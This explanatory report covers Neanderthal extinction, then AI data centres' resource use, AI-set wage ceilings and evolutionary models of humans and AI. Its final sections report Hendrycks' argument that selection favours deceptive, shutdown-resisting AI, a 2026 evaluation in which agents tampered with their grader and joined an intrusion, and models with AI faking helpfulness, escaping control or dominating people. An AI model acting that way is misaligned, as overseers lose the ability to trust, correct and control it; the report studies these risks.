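Researchers have attributed very few Neanderthal injuries to modern humans. The best-known candidate is a deep cut in a rib of Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man found in a cave in Iraq. In 2009 Steven Churchill and colleagues compared the cut with damage that stone points did to animal carcasses, and thought a light thrown spear was the most likely cause. Modern humans may have been the only people in the region with such weapons, but the researchers could not rule out an accident or a fight between Neanderthals.

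Other cases are weaker. A Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire in France had a healed skull wound, probably from a sharp tool, but there is no evidence of who held it. At Les Rois, also in France, excavators found a child's jaw with butchery marks among modern human remains, and researchers disagree about whether the child was a Neanderthal. Someone also butchered the Neanderthals at Goyet, apparently for food. The victims whose DNA researchers could study were unrelated women or girls and two young boys, and chemical evidence suggests the group was not local. Researchers don't know whether the killers were Neanderthals or modern humans.

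So few cases are weak evidence of peace, because even enough killing to wipe out the Neanderthals would leave little trace. If killing had caused a decline of 3 per cent per generation, enough to eliminate 10,000 Neanderthals in about 7,000 years, roughly 3 in every 100 would have died that way. The 27 individuals in Bossoms Mesa and colleagues' study would then be expected to include fewer than one victim. Even the 8.5 per cent decline needed to eliminate the population within 2,600 years would raise that to only about two. Many fatal wounds never touch bone, and most Neanderthal skeletons survive only as fragments. Injuries also can't show how often modern humans drove Neanderthals away from good hunting grounds without hurting anyone, which would still be interference competition.

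Larger massacres would have wiped out the Neanderthals much faster. When Degioanni and colleagues cut adult survival by 10 per cent to represent war or an epidemic, their simulated population collapsed almost at once. The real decline lasted much longer, which is evidence against continuous killing on that scale across the Neanderthals' whole range, but not against occasional raids or local wars.

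### What researchers thought in 2020

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked researchers to rate from 0 to 6 how much different causes had contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. The 216 respondents gave demographic causes an average rating of 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competition 2.40. They disagreed more about environment and competition than about demography.

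Competition scored low partly because its score averages five possible advantages of modern humans: social, economic, technological, cognitive and physical. A researcher who gave social advantages the full 6 and the others 0 would have a competition score of only 1.2. On their own, social advantages scored 3.19, almost the same as climate at 3.20 and slightly above inbreeding at 3.12. Small population size scored highest, at 4.44. But a small population is also easier to outcompete, so a researcher could consistently give high scores to both population size and competition.

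About 29 per cent of the researchers invited by email replied, and others joined through Twitter, so the sample may not represent the field. The answers also predate the genetic studies of 2026. Respondents' political attitudes did not reliably predict which causes they favoured, which is some reassurance about bias. But the survey compared researchers at a single time, so it doesn't refute Sahlins and Osborne's claim that theories of the extinction reflect the fears of the society that produces them.

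### What the case can support as a comparison

The Neanderthals' disappearance is weak evidence that a more capable newcomer will peacefully displace a similar population. Modern humans may have been more capable, and Shultz and colleagues' comparison favours the view that they had some kind of advantage, but it wasn't necessarily better use of resources. The encounter also may not have been peaceful. Conditions varied so much across the Neanderthals' range that the main cause may have differed between Belgium and Iberia.

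A small, steady loss would have been enough to eliminate the Neanderthals, and it could have come from hunger, fewer births, people joining another group or occasional killing. A population's disappearance after a newcomer arrives therefore does not by itself show how the newcomer caused it.

Large numbers protect a population much better against bad luck than against steady decline. The Allee effect that drove 1,000 simulated Neanderthals to extinction would be negligible among eight billion people. But if each generation were about 3 per cent smaller than the last, eight billion people would fall to one in roughly 17,000 years, only about two and a half times as long as 10,000 Neanderthals would take. Such a decline would stop if births recovered as numbers fell. Neanderthals apparently recovered this way after the cold period some 65,000 years ago, and none of the evidence shows why they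 did not recover again.

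## Do AI systems compete with people for what people need to live?

The data centres that run AI systems use electricity, water and land, which people also use. In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, Korecki and Carissimo (2026) follow Butler in describing data centres, not entirely seriously, as living things. They write that data centres compete with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with people for water and energy. Yet people keep building more of them, so Korecki and Carissimo ask whether the data centre is a parasite or gives back as much as it takes.

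AI can also compete with people less directly, by taking over the work that pays for most people's food and shelter.

### Electricity, water, land and chips

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh the whole world used that year, based on figures in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 per cent of world demand. In November 2026 it projected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

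Only part of this electricity goes to AI. Walayat Hussain, who leads an AI laboratory at the Australian Catholic University, says in the Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* that data centres were already running video streaming and online banking before the recent AI boom. But electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for all data centres.

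Estimates of water use vary much more. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites an IEA projection that data centres will consume 1.2 trillion litres in 2030. A United Nations University study, described in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), projects 9.3 trillion. The second figure is nearly eight times the first, even though, according to the Canadian radio station CJWW, it covers only the water used to generate electricity and leaves out cooling. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) shows that US estimates can differ about 24-fold depending on the method.

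Even 9.3 trillion litres is a small part of what people use. In 2022 they took 3,855 trillion litres from rivers, lakes and aquifers, 71 per cent of it for farming, according to *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025). UNRIC compares the 9.3 trillion litres with the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, which is about 20 litres per person per day, a bare minimum. The world withdraws about 1,300 litres per person per day when farms and industry are included.

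The United Nations University also estimated how much land data centres take up through their energy infrastructure and supply chains. The table uses its figures for water and land, and compares the land area with the roughly 48 million square kilometres that people use for crops and pasture.

| Resource | Data centres in 2025 | Data centres in 2030 (projected) | Total human use |
|---|---|---|---|
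| Electricity | 485 TWh (1.7%) | 950 to 1,000 TWh (about 3%) | 28,600 TWh in 2025 |
| Water, for electricity only | 4.5 trillion litres (0.12%) | 9.3 trillion litres (0.24% of 2022 use) | 3,855 trillion litres in 2022 |
| Land | 6,900 km² (0.01%) | 14,500 km² (0.03% of current farmland) | About 48 million km² of farmland |

Shares this small do not threaten human survival, but they may not stay small. If data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years, it would match the whole world's 2025 consumption in about 30 years. Nobody has shown that growth will last that long, and the IEA thinks equipment shortages have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely.

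One of those shortages is in chips. The agency expects high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. A chip shortage can make phones and cars more expensive, but people don't need chips to live. In Tilman's theory, two populations can coexist when different resources limit them. Chips and grid connections currently limit data centres, while people need food, water and shelter to survive. If manufacturers and grid operators catch up with demand, land and energy could become the main limits on data centres, and the overlap with people's needs would matter more.

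### Local strain

The burden is much heavier in some places. In Ireland, data centres used 21 per cent of all metered electricity in 2023, more than the country's urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres draw on water supplies during long droughts, according to UNRIC. In Uruguay, a company was planning a water-intensive data centre when a drought in 2023 made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The data centre would have added to demand for the same water, though it did not cause the shortage.

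Data centres are often clustered. Almost half of US capacity is in five regions, according to *The environmental impact of ICT*, and one large data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households. The IEA expects data centres to raise local electricity prices where supply is already tight, but thinks prices can fall where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs of power stations and grids.

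Data centres can also change which resources they use, much as a species might shift its niche. Many cool their equipment by evaporating water. Masanet describes an alternative in which outside air cools liquid flowing through sealed pipes. If the computers can run with liquid at 45°C, this works in air as warm as 40°C, so it would suit most climates most of the time. Other changes would increase the overlap with what people need. Switching from coal to bioenergy cuts the carbon emissions of electricity by 70 per cent on average, but takes more than thirty times as much water and a hundred times as much land.

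The strain that data centres put on local supplies is a reason to choose their sites carefully, and it can be an emergency for a town in a drought. It would limit human survival only if people could not bring in supplies, move the data centres or restrict their use. But a household can go without electricity in a country that has plenty because it can't pay the bill, and most people depend on paid work to pay for what they need.

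### When a machine sets the wage

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a translator's work for 2 dollars, including its share of chips, electricity and repairs. A firm that can get the same translation from either has no reason to pay the translator more than about 2 dollars an hour. This limit is approximate because switching takes time and money, and the two translations may differ in quality.

Suppose the translator needs 20 dollars a day to live and raise children. For an eight-hour day, that makes the subsistence wage 2.50 dollars an hour. At 2 dollars an hour, the translator earns 16 dollars a day, which is 4 dollars short, and would have to work ten hours to make up the difference. If the machine's cost fell to 1 dollar an hour, the translator would need to work 20 hours a day, and at 80 cents, 25 hours, which is impossible. The translator would then have to find better-paid work, get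 money from somewhere else, or go without. Some people might manage to live on slightly less than 2.50 an hour but not to raise children, which over generations is enough to make a population shrink.

Under Tilman's rule, the competitor that can persist on the lowest level of a resource wins. Competition between a translator and a machine is similar. The machine stays in use as long as the work earns at least 2 dollars an hour, but the translator cannot live on less than 2.50. However, the translator can change jobs, unlike *Paramecium*.

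A minimum wage of 2.50 an hour would not save the translator's job, because the firm would use the machine instead. A tax of 50 cents on each hour of the machine's work would save it, because the firm would then be willing to pay a translator up to 2.50 an hour. Customers would then pay more for translation.

Recent economic models contain the same ceiling. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), firms buy AI or the labour it can replace, whichever is cheaper. During the transition to AI, the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI. Once AI is cheaper, these workers all move to jobs building AI, where they earn what they add to output, which may or may not cover their living costs. Other workers do work that AI cannot do but the final product requires, and their wage grows with total output. For example, if a court accepts only translations certified by a person, cheap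 machine translation could increase the demand for certifiers. The ceiling therefore applies to workers whose whole job a machine can do, and rising wages for other people could hide it in the average.

The ceiling can also fall quickly, so a worker who can match the machine's price this year may not be able to next year. The IEA reports that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But energy is only part of a machine's cost, and long tasks done by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

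### Comparative advantage

Even if machines become better than people at everything, people could still gain by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo made the equivalent point in 1817 when he argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes every good more efficiently, provided each concentrates on the goods it gives up least to make. Economists call this comparative advantage.

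Suppose a machine can translate 30 pages or cook six meals in an hour, while a person can translate one page or cook one meal. The machine is better at both jobs, but it could translate five pages in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could translate only one. The person and the machine's owner are both better off if they trade three pages for each meal. The person gets three pages for an hour of cooking instead of the one they could have translated, and the owner gives up three pages for a meal instead of five.

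The problem is that an hour of the person's work may earn too little to live on. If anyone can run another such machine for 2 dollars an hour, and it cooks six meals in that time, each meal costs 33 cents to cook. Nobody will pay the person more than that for the one meal they can cook in an hour. Translating would pay about 7 cents an hour, so cooking is five times better, as the theory predicts, but the person still needs 2.50 dollars. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade will leave both sides better off than no trade, but not that either side can live on what it earns.

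How much a person can earn depends heavily on how scarce the machines are. If there were so few that each rented for 60 dollars an hour, an hour of the person's cooking would be worth 10 dollars, because it would save ten minutes of machine time. A shortage of AI chips therefore helps support wages, and building more chips weakens that support. AI companies can add machines whenever the rent exceeds the cost of making one, whereas the countries in Ricardo's example could not add workers in this way.

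*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose between people and AI when assembling teams. A worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine, but people differ from AI in their mix of abilities. In one of the paper's examples, AI becomes steadily better at productive work but remains poor at coordinating it. People whose strength is productive work lose their jobs. Coordinators keep theirs through comparative advantage, because they make teams of AI workers more productive. Wages still fall for both groups.

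All this assumes that machines or their owners pay for what they want instead of taking it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI far stronger than people, and indifferent to them, would often have reason not to take everything. If several such AIs competed for human output, people could flee the greediest. A single AI that expected to stay in power would take only part of what people made, because ruined people would produce less in future. Even an AI with no long-term interest in people might pay for goods in advance if people otherwise refused to produce more than they needed to survive.

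Each of these arguments works only if people make something the AI wants and cannot easily get another way. An AI that could cook a meal for 33 cents would lose little if people stopped cooking. The threat to produce only enough for survival also requires people to have the land and tools to feed themselves.

### Dearer land and energy

AI could make manufactured goods and services much cheaper while land stayed as scarce as before. Whether land would then become more expensive depends on what people do with the money they save. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works this out in a model with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. The result is

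total land rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the whole stock of the general resource, qX is the amount spent on automated goods, and β and γ measure how much people care about land and about the general resource.

If β and γ are equal and M is 100, spending 40 on automated goods leaves total land rent at 60. If automation makes those goods so cheap that people get all they want for 10, rent rises to 90, because people use part of the money they save to bid for the same land. But if people respond to the low prices by buying so much more that their spending rises to 60, rent falls to 40. So in the model, AI raises the price of land only if the amount of automated goods people want grows more slowly than the goods get cheaper.

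In Song's model, a person's access to land depends on what they own. When β equals γ, their share of the land's services is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. In a population of 100, someone with 1 per cent of each gets 1 per cent of the land's services. Someone with the same purchasing power but no land gets half a per cent, and someone with no land and almost no other purchasing power gets almost nothing, however cheap automated goods become. The model has no labour market, so it shows what happens to people without income but not how many people would be in that position.

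Higher land and energy prices could widen the gap between the translator's living costs and the most the translator can earn. Suppose that of the $2.50 the translator needs per hour, $2 goes on housing, food and energy and 50 cents on everything else. If AI halves the price of everything else, but higher land and energy prices raise the cost of housing, food and energy by half, the translator needs $3.25. The machine also uses energy. If energy makes up 50 cents of its $2 hourly cost and rises in price by half, the most the translator can earn rises to $2.25. The gap doubles from 50 cents to $1. The price rise hurts the translator more because a larger share of the translator's costs goes on scarce resources.

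### What happened to working horses

Horses went through something like this. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), puts the peak number of working horses in England at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines had taken over much of the heavy work. By 1924 motor vehicles had reduced the number to under 2 million. Farms in the United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Clark writes that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

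Tractors displaced horses without conflict and without a shortage of hay. Owners stopped breeding horses that cost more than they earned, and sold many of the existing ones for slaughter. American horse numbers later recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them, rather than because their labour is cheap.

However, the comparison between people and horses fails in several ways. A horse owned nothing, so it lived on whatever its owner chose to spend on it. Unlike people, horses could not vote to tax the machines that replaced them or retrain for other jobs. Their owners also decided whether they bred, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children.

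People are already using this power against data centres. According to Politis' *AI Data Centres Could Consume 945 TWh of Electricity by 2030* (2026), more than 300 cities, towns and counties in the United States have banned or suspended new ones. In the first three months of 2026, organised opposition helped delay or cancel 75 major projects worth more than 130 billion dollars. In July the governor of New York ordered a moratorium on the largest data centres. These measures restrict buildings and their use of local resources, but they do much less to protect a translator's wage, because a machine in another state can do the translating.

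### Living on capital or transfers

People also own the machines, at least for now. If the translator's firm saves money by switching to AI, its owners get higher profits or its customers get lower prices. A translator with enough shares in the firm could lose the job and still be better off. At a return of 5 per cent a year, an income of 20 dollars a day takes about 146,000 dollars of capital. Covering only the 4-dollar shortfall takes about 29,000 dollars. But the people most likely to need that income often have the least savings.

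It also matters which assets people own. In Song's model, chips are a good investment only while computing capacity limits output. If better software keeps getting more out of the same chips, and people don't want more of what the chips produce, the income from owning chips falls almost to zero. Land is safer when automation pushes rents up.

Governments could instead tax the gains from AI and pay people an income, as Moravec proposed for robot industries. The goods to support everyone would exist, since firms replace workers with AI when it produces the same output at lower cost. A payment of 4 dollars a day would bring the translator back to subsistence. But people would also need to keep enough political influence to insist on it.

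Such payments may be hardest to arrange across borders. The United States and China hold more than 90 per cent of the world's specialised AI computing capacity, according to UNRIC, and over 150 countries have little or none. A country whose translators and programmers lose work to machines abroad can tax the local customers who buy the service, but it has no direct claim on most of the profits.

Growth could also make necessities cheaper. A translator whose pay is capped at 2 dollars can still get by if living costs 1.50. Better crop management, cheaper construction or more abundant power might lower living costs that far even if land became more expensive. AI's effects on energy demand could roughly cancel out. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent if companies adopted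 them widely. But machines have been getting cheaper much faster than housing. Once the machine costs the same as the translator's living expenses, those expenses have to fall at least as fast as the machine's cost for the translator to stay above subsistence without other income.

### Do buyers prefer human work?

Buyers might also pay extra for work done by a person, as many do for handmade goods. The translator would need them to pay at least 2.50 dollars, 25 per cent more than the machine's price of 2 dollars.

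The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this kind of preference in a market experiment in their paper *Creative destruction*, published in October 2026. They recruited 1,025 people in the United States. In the first study, 296 participants each designed three simple computer games, starting from plain versions of familiar ones such as falling blocks. They gave instructions to an AI coding agent in three rounds and tried the game between rounds. In the second study, 180 professionals from creative industries, 51 of them from video games, did the same. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single message with its own idea for improving a game, and the same coding agent carried it out. The model could not test or revise the game.

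The 296 participants in the first study and 549 new ones in the third then acted as buyers. They stated the most they would pay, up to 1 dollar, to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered more paid that price and played the improved game. Their offer affected whether they bought the game but not the price, so they had no reason to understate it. The designers received what buyers were willing to pay, so they had an incentive to make good games.

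In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's, 21 per cent less. The professionals came closer to the AI than the amateurs did. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative and more polished, and the best human games were no better than the AI's best. AI also wrote the human designers' code, so the experiment tested whether human direction added value to AI labour. On average, a single message from another AI added more value than human direction did.

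The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game and left the others to guess. Across all the studies, buyers who were not told offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' games, and buyers who were told offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Buyers who had to guess could not tell the two kinds apart. Buyers offered no more when they were told that their money would go to the human designer. The experiment cannot rule out a small preference for human work, but it would very likely have detected one large enough to make up a 21 per cent shortfall and add a 25 per cent premium.

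The result applies best to products that people use without meeting the maker. Buyers might care more about who teaches their children or plays the violin at their wedding, because the person is part of what they are buying. Conlon and Schwardmann also think their result may not extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

Even a strong preference for human work can support wages only if the buyers have money. A translator who earns 2 dollars an hour cannot pay much extra for a human violinist. If most wages fell to the cost of a machine, demand for human work would have to come mainly from people with capital or from governments, and the number of jobs would depend on how much they chose to spend on human company, care and performance.

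## Does natural selection act on AI, and what do models of humans and AI together predict?

A firm that replaces a translator with a machine chooses the machine for its price and quality. Many such choices determine which AI systems become common, and companies build later systems from the ones that did well. If this process works like natural selection, it will favor the systems that are best at spreading, which may not be the ones that serve people best.

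### Does AI meet the conditions?

Natural selection needs reproduction, inherited variation and unequal success. AI systems loosely meet these conditions. A company reproduces a model by running more copies of it or by training a new model on the old one's output. Training makes models differ, successors inherit some of their predecessors' behaviour, and some models attract more money and chips than others.

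Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection would favour AI systems that act against human interests. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its own AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it earns more whenever an undetected offence is profitable, and other companies copy it. Over many rounds, deception and resistance to being switched off could spread without anyone designing them. Hendrycks called such traits selfish, but the word implies no motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand, because people then have less control.

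The argument describes an incentive but includes no estimate of its size. If fines and lost customers cost more than undetected offences earn, the law-abiding AI spreads instead.

Hintze tested the three conditions directly in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), using tiny models of at most about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models could reproduce, and their offspring inherited changes. When a hundred of them competed for a fixed amount of computing, selection raised the share of a model's offspring that were exact copies of it from about 5.5 per cent to an average of 92 per cent after 16 generations. Other lineages adapted to a simple task when their success depended on it, while anything that did not affect their success gradually decayed, including facts they had carried from the start. By the same logic, an AI's helpfulness to people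 would last only if it also helped the AI to spread.

Exact copies cannot evolve, however, because they do not vary. In another of Hintze's experiments, 12 of 100 populations stopped varying because most changes were harmful and the models that avoided them left more working offspring. When Hintze tried a form of reproduction that allows variation on one of the smallest real language models available, the offspring kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Breeding a population of good copies of a large model would cost far too much at present. Hintze concludes that large, capable models do not evolve this way today. If they evolve, it is because companies copy and modify them.

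### Breeding as a kind of selection

Breeding is a form of selection, and *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009) treats it as a special case of natural selection, in which the breeder is part of the animal's environment. This counters one reply to Hendrycks, that natural selection doesn't apply to AI because people breed it as they breed dogs. Breeders also get traits they did not choose, because those traits happen to come with the ones they wanted.

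In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that living things evolved drives to survive and dominate because they had to find food and avoid danger for billions of years. A language model has no such history. Its makers and users select it for usefulness, and if its electricity failed, it would do nothing to restore it. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, and worries more about chatbots that encourage people's delusions than about chatbots that seek power.

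This is a good reason not to assume that AI has an animal's instincts. But companies can select only for what they measure, and a model can score well on a test without being useful. In an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, much of what about 1,200 AI agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into another company's computers. An agent doesn't need an evolved drive to tamper with its grading if tampering raises its score.

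A competitor can eliminate its rival without any desire to dominate, as *Paramecium aurelia* did with *P. caudatum*. Heylighen's argument therefore counts more against deliberate conquest by AI than against displacement through competition.

### Helping people as insurance

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examine that idea mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They find that selection favours AI systems that help people only if people give something back to those systems. Dependence alone is not enough, because if an AI's help makes people richer and more numerous, every AI benefits, including those that gave no help.

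The individuals in the model are AI instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that share a pattern of behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year.

In each cycle of the model, an AI instance earns resources, such as revenue, that can pay for more instances. A "self-directed" instance spends all of them on multiplying. An "aligned" instance spends a fraction of them on a service to people, such as public-health work. This meaning of "aligned" is much narrower than acting as people intend. For example, if a translation agent does exactly what its clients ask and its owner spends all the profit on more such agents, the agent is aligned in the ordinary sense but would seem to count as self-directed in the model.

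An AI lineage can benefit from helping people because its instances share software, data, hardware and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If people repair the instances that have helped them and leave the others, helping works like insurance against such faults.

Suppose a shared failure happens once in 50 cycles, helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources, and people restore every instance that helped and no others. The lineage cannot recover by itself. The table compares lineages after 50 cycles that include one failure.

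| Share of instances that help | Final size, as a percentage of a lineage whose instances all helped at no cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 6.1 |
| 20% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.6 |

A lineage whose instances never help grows fastest until the failure destroys it. If they all help, the lineage survives the failure intact, but helping slows its growth in the other 49 cycles, and the lost growth compounds. The lineage does best when 20 per cent of its instances help. Each of these gives up a tenth of its resources, so the lineage gives up 2 per cent in total, which equals its chance of failure in any cycle.

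### The share that selection favours

In general, selection favours the aligned share

f* = p[1 + (1 − s)B]/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(A/H)/r

where

- f* is the share of aligned instances in the lineage that grows fastest in the long run;
- p is the probability of a shared failure in each cycle;
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's resources;
- s is how accurately people direct their support: they support an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s;
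- r is the difference between those two probabilities, or 2s − 1;
- B is the reward people give a supported instance in a normal cycle, as a fraction of what a self-directed instance earns;
- H is the number of instances that human help provides after a failure for each instance supported;
- A is the number that each instance can provide after a failure without human help.

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The formula applies when people support aligned instances more often than others (s above 0.5) and the extra reward is smaller than the loss from helping (rB below c). If the reward is at least as large as the loss, selection favours a fully aligned lineage. If people support both kinds equally, it favours none.

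The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is a deduction for help that goes to instances that didn't earn it, and the third is a deduction for the lineage's ability to recover by itself.

Without rewards (B = 0) and with perfect targeting (s = 1), the formula becomes f* = p/c − (1 − p)(A/H). If p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and the AI cannot recover without people, f* is 0.02/0.10, or 0.20, the best share in the table above. If the AI's own recovery capacity is a tenth of the human one, the subtracted term is 0.98 × 0.1, and f* falls to about 0.10. Once the AI's capacity passes about a fifth of the human one, selection favours no helping, even though people are much better at repairs.

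Small mistakes in targeting do similar damage, as these values of f* show:

| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | AI cannot recover by itself | AI's recovery capacity is a tenth of the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 |

Rewards in normal times work much better than help after rare failures. With perfect targeting and no independent recovery, a reward of 0.05, half the cost of helping, doubles f* to 0.40. A reward of 0.10 covers the cost and raises f* to 1. Customers who pay enough to cover a service's cost provide such a reward, so the case without rewards fits free public services better than ordinary sales.

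### When is the help enough?

The share that is best for an AI lineage may be too small for people. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows by itself, that aligned AI adds to this growth and that self-directed AI subtracts from it:

human growth rate = g + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here g is human growth without AI, f is the aligned share, β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ measures how strongly AI affects people and rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans.

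If Λ can rise without limit, g eventually becomes irrelevant, and humans need an aligned share above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). That threshold is 0.15 if a unit of aligned activity does about 5.7 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. An aligned share of 0.20 then produces a net benefit of 0.20 × 5.7 − 0.80, or about 0.3 units. A share of 0.10 produces 0.10 × 5.7 − 0.90, a net harm of about 0.3 units, so humans decline even though some AI systems still help them.

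The human decline continues to extinction if AI can outgrow humans without their help. Lo and Zhao measure a lineage's unaided growth per cycle as p ln A + (1 − p) ln m, where m is the number of instances each self-directed instance becomes in a normal cycle. If m is 1.5, p is 0.02 and A is 0.1, the lineage grows by an average of 42 per cent a cycle. One human generation spans 25 to 120 cycles, so no human population could keep up.

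### How the incentive to help can disappear

Selection can remove a lineage's dependence on people, which made helping them worthwhile. A lineage could put resources into its own backup equipment instead of helping people. With perfect targeting, if people can replace each supported instance with one new one, each unit of resources put into helping yields 10 units of recovery after a failure. If backup equipment yields more than 10 units for the same resources, selection switches entirely from helping to equipment, and the lineage still invests in recovery but people no longer benefit.

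Growth alone can have the same effect, which Lo and Zhao call dilution. If people can repair only a limited number of instances after each failure, doubling the AI population halves the human help each instance can expect, while its own recovery capacity stays the same. In the example where that capacity was a tenth of the human one, one doubling raises the ratio to a fifth, and the aligned share that selection favours drops from about 0.10 to almost zero. A failure can temporarily reverse this by shrinking the AI population, but if AI can keep growing unaided, helping eventually disappears for good.

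Dilution is more serious for some kinds of repair than for others. A technician who is replacing one damaged server cannot replace another at the same time, but one software patch can fix every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao use limited repairs to study dilution and unlimited repairs elsewhere in the paper.

People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve support. Checking takes effort, but everyone can benefit from the helpful AI it encourages. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, people who do not check have slightly more children, and checking dies out. Checking can survive if checkers gain something extra, but only once enough people do it.

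The model requires many checkers because a randomly chosen person makes each decision about support. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, targeting must be more than about 85.5 per cent accurate for any helping to survive, even when AI cannot recover by itself. If checkers are always right and everyone else guesses, more than 71 per cent of people must be checkers.

In reality, a few engineers and managers make most of these decisions, and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. Free riding could still undermine inspections, for example if each country relied on another to pay for them. But that is a political problem, and it could develop without generations of differences in family size.

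### Why full dependence protects people

The outcome is different in a version of the model where AI cannot recover at all without people. When humans decline, they can repair less after each failure, so the AI population shrinks too. It then does less harm to people, and humans can recover. As long as AI's effect on people has an upper limit, the human population never dwindles permanently to zero, even if the favoured aligned share is too small to support human growth. In one simulation, that share was 0.20, and humans needed 0.32 to grow. Humans declined, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered, and AI began to grow again.

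This partly supports Butler's expectation. Dependence prevents extinction in the model, but it doesn't guarantee that machines treat people well in the meantime. The model also leaves out chance events in small populations. The simulation tracks logarithms of population size, so neither humans nor AI can reach zero, whereas a real population could die out at a low point in the cycle.

Even if AI can recover without people, a larger human population gives it more reason to help them, because more people can offer more repairs. Lo and Zhao simulated the race between human population growth and AI's growing influence 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of runs, the aligned share passed the level humans needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, five failures in the first generation held AI back while the human population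 grew. An unsuccessful run had only one failure, and AI became too influential before it had enough reason to help humans.

### Can people enforce good behaviour?

People could also penalise self-directed instances by limiting how many copies they can make. Suppose helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent, escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. At a penalty of 10 per cent, self-directed instances still grow fastest. At 30 per cent, genuinely helpful instances grow fastest, but at 90 per cent, fakers do, because honest instances lose too much growth when inspectors misjudge them. Only penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent favour genuine helping, so better inspection may do more good than harsher penalties.

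These penalties also work only while people can impose them. If people withdraw them and provide no targeted support, and helping reduces a lineage's size relative to self-directed ones by 5 per cent each cycle, lineages that always help will fall to about 8 per cent of their original relative size after 50 cycles, or one human generation.

People's ability to manage without AI may fade in a similar way. Lo and Zhao assume that this independence protects people when AI fails but slows their growth. In one example, independence reduces people's growth by 30 per cent, and AI fails once in 500 cycles. With 50 cycles per human generation, selection favours independence in about 32 per cent of people, while effective control requires 40 per cent. More reliable AI would widen the gap, because people would have less reason to stay independent.

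### A model in which people and AI both benefit

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, April 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models the relationship between humans and AI as a mutualism, in which both benefit, provided that institutions regulate it. Its simulations track human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict.

From its standard starting point, the simulation settles into coexistence with little conflict. Chakraborty then tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. AI usually dominated when it was highly developed at the start. The coexistence score fell from 0.991 to 0.320 without governance, and to 0.352 with so much governance that AI developed too little to be useful.

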